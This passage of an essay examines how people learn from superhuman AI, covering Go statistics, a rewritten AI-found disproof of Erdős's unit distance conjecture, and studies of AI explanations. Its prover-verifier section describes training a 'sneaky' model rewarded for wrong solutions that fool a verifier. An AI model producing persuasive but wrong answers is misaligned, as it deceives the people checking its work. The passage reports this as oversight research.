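The evidence from professional Go covers many more people. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that surprised the commentators. Shin, Kim and colleagues (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to analyse more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after such programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

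The researchers suggest that AI may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. Imitation could produce a similar pattern. A professional who memorises a program's unusual opening would be playing a good move, which would count as new if no human had played it before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look at positions that players are unlikely to have studied with a program, such as those late in a complicated game. Players who had memorised the program's moves would gain little there unless they also understood why the moves worked. The data are also historical, so other changes in how professionals train could account for some of the improvement.

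### Rewriting a machine's proof

Mathematicians can learn from an AI's finished result by rewriting it for one another. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from each of its nine authors.

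In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 other points at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all these distances one unit. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows slowly. The number of pairs can be written as a power of *n*, and for Erdős's grids the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1 as *n* grows.

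OpenAI's model found arrangements that keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. Number theorists can treat the points of Erdős's grid as the whole numbers of a number system that includes the square root of −1. The model used larger and larger number systems, which correspond to grids in more and more dimensions. Each grid has very many steps that become one unit long when the grid is flattened onto a plane, so flattening all the grid points within a certain region gives a set of points with many unit distances.

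The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose there were 100^*f* points and 110^*f* pairs, where *f* grows with the number of dimensions. The exponent would be

log(110^*f*) ÷ log(100^*f*) = log 110 ÷ log 100 ≈ 1.02,

however large *f* became. In the mathematicians' worked example the exponent is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

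### What the rewriting added and what it cost

The rewritten proof is simpler than the AI's original, which relied on several prime numbers at once. After reading the original, Will Sawin, one of the nine, realised that a single prime, such as 101, would be enough. Another author, Victor Wang, says the whole argument now takes a few pages for someone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. By contrast, *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version that has 14,831 lines of Lean and assumes two earlier theorems. A separate formal version has about 33,000 lines.

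Alon and colleagues also traced the proof's main ideas to published papers, some of which the AI's paper had not properly cited. Sawin explained why people had probably missed the argument. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and use more and more of its points. Whichever system a mathematician picks, this gives the same result as the grid, so there is no sign that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail.

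Sawin could also say that the method was likely to fail on a related problem, which asks how few different distances *n* points can have. Each prime helps much less there, while the obstacle is about as large. Working out what would happen if the question changed is one test of understanding, and nobody could have done it from the bare result. Other people soon began to build on the proof. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a paper by Sawin on an explicit bound and an online discussion of the best possible exponent that began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

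Not everyone gained the same understanding from the proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine authors, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and answered with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in the subject than people had suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture might have required.

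Nobody has published how many hours the rewriting took. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, was soon convinced that it was correct, and then spent much of a weekend thinking about improvements. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that if the same experts had spent about as long looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. If she is right, digesting the proof took about as much expert effort as discovering it would have. But she added that without the AI's claim, nobody had a particular reason to assemble those experts.

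The proof was also short enough to attract volunteers to check the details. Wang suspected that people would have been less willing if the final argument had been a bit longer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is far longer, so it may be some time before people read it.

### Training AI to write solutions that people can check

Experts cannot rewrite every answer an AI produces, so researchers have tried to make the AI's writing easier to check. But a model may learn to convince people without learning to be right. Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

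In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using school mathematics. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably judge whether the original model's solutions were correct, but they became slower and less accurate as the training continued.

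The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier. The prover wrote solutions, and the verifier estimated whether each was correct. Half the time they told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the other half they told it to be sneaky and rewarded it for wrong solutions that did. In each new round they trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it became harder to fool.

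Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the prover was solving many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The training therefore kept solutions readable as the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than they had been at the start.

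The sneaky solutions also became harder for contractors to catch, although the evidence is from a pilot study with design flaws. The training worked when the verifier had between about one-sixtieth and one-thousandth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard to read when the two had equal power. The training also requires problems with known answers, so that researchers know which solutions to reward.

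### Learning from a wrong explanation

Someone who can check a solution may still be unable to solve the next problem alone, so to measure what people learn from an AI's explanations, researchers have to test them without the AI. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 people on classifying buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified 6 pictures alone, then 12 with or without an AI's help, and then another 6 alone.

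The AI's verdict was always correct. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw a correct explanation, and others saw an incorrect explanation, which justified the verdict by describing features of a different style. At the end, everyone wrote a description of each style. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two people.

| | Before | With the AI | After | Score for descriptions |
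|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Verdict only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations from an AI damaged people's later ability to classify buildings, but the figures give this little support. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower afterwards than those who had seen correct ones. That difference was not statistically significant, and they had already been almost 7 points behind before the AI gave any help. Their scores rose by about 11 points, compared with about 14 for people who had seen correct explanations or only the AI's verdict, and they finished well ahead of people who had no AI.

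The descriptions provide clearer evidence of harm. People who had read incorrect explanations learned to name the styles more accurately, but they wrote significantly worse descriptions of what distinguished the styles than people who had seen only the verdict. Similarly, a doctor could learn from a program which moles to worry about, but teach her students the wrong reason for worrying.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) objects that experiments with incorrect explanations have measured accuracy, which may change because people trust the AI less, even if they understand it just as well. The description scores partly address this objection because they measure what people could say about the styles once the AI was gone.

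In this experiment, people who read correct explanations improved no more than those who saw only the verdict, and their descriptions were no better. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) had a similar result with another image task. Explanations helped people considerably while the AI was present but did not notably improve their lasting knowledge.

Explanations may teach more if they address what a particular learner has got wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared the AI's answer with the one the person was likely to give. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, built an assistant that infers a learner's misconceptions from their actions and suggests only what is needed to correct them. In their user study, it corrected 90 percent of students' misconceptions. However,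 the assistant works from an organised description of what there is to know about the task, and nobody has such a description for a sign of cancer that only a neural network responds to.

### What the successes share

The people who learned most from a machine already had concepts close to the new one. The grandmasters knew that provoking a pawn to advance can weaken a king, but had to learn to use the idea in an unfamiliar plan. Number theorists already used the sequences of number systems in OpenAI's proof, though for other purposes. In the search model of explanation, the search was short because these people shared many concepts with the explainer.

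Gowers suggested a way to measure the distance. He would give an expert the shortest series of hints that let her reconstruct a proof. If the hints take up *k* bits and the reconstruction then takes time *t*, the proof's difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible series of hints, so ten more bits would mean about a thousand times as many possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Later hints might be to generalise Erdős's grid, and then to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for a celebrated human proof about distinct distances. If a machine's result needed a very long list, people might take years to absorb it even if it were correct.

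The successful projects could also test whether people had learned anything. Schut and colleagues tested people on new puzzles, and the mathematicians could check each step of their own version. Spitzer's participants were right 86 percent of the time while they could see incorrect explanations, so their misunderstanding would have been easy to miss without the later tests.

Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98 percent of the concepts they extracted, mostly because an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn them well enough. Their success with four grandmasters is weak evidence about how much of the rest people could learn.

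Dermatologists could try the chess method on a skin classifier. They could collect photographs where experienced doctors disagreed with the program and a biopsy proved the program right. One group of doctors would study some of these with the program's diagnoses, while another group studied random photographs. Both groups would then judge new photographs without the program. If the first group did better, they would have learned something from the program. If they could also say which feature they were using, other doctors could test it against biopsies.
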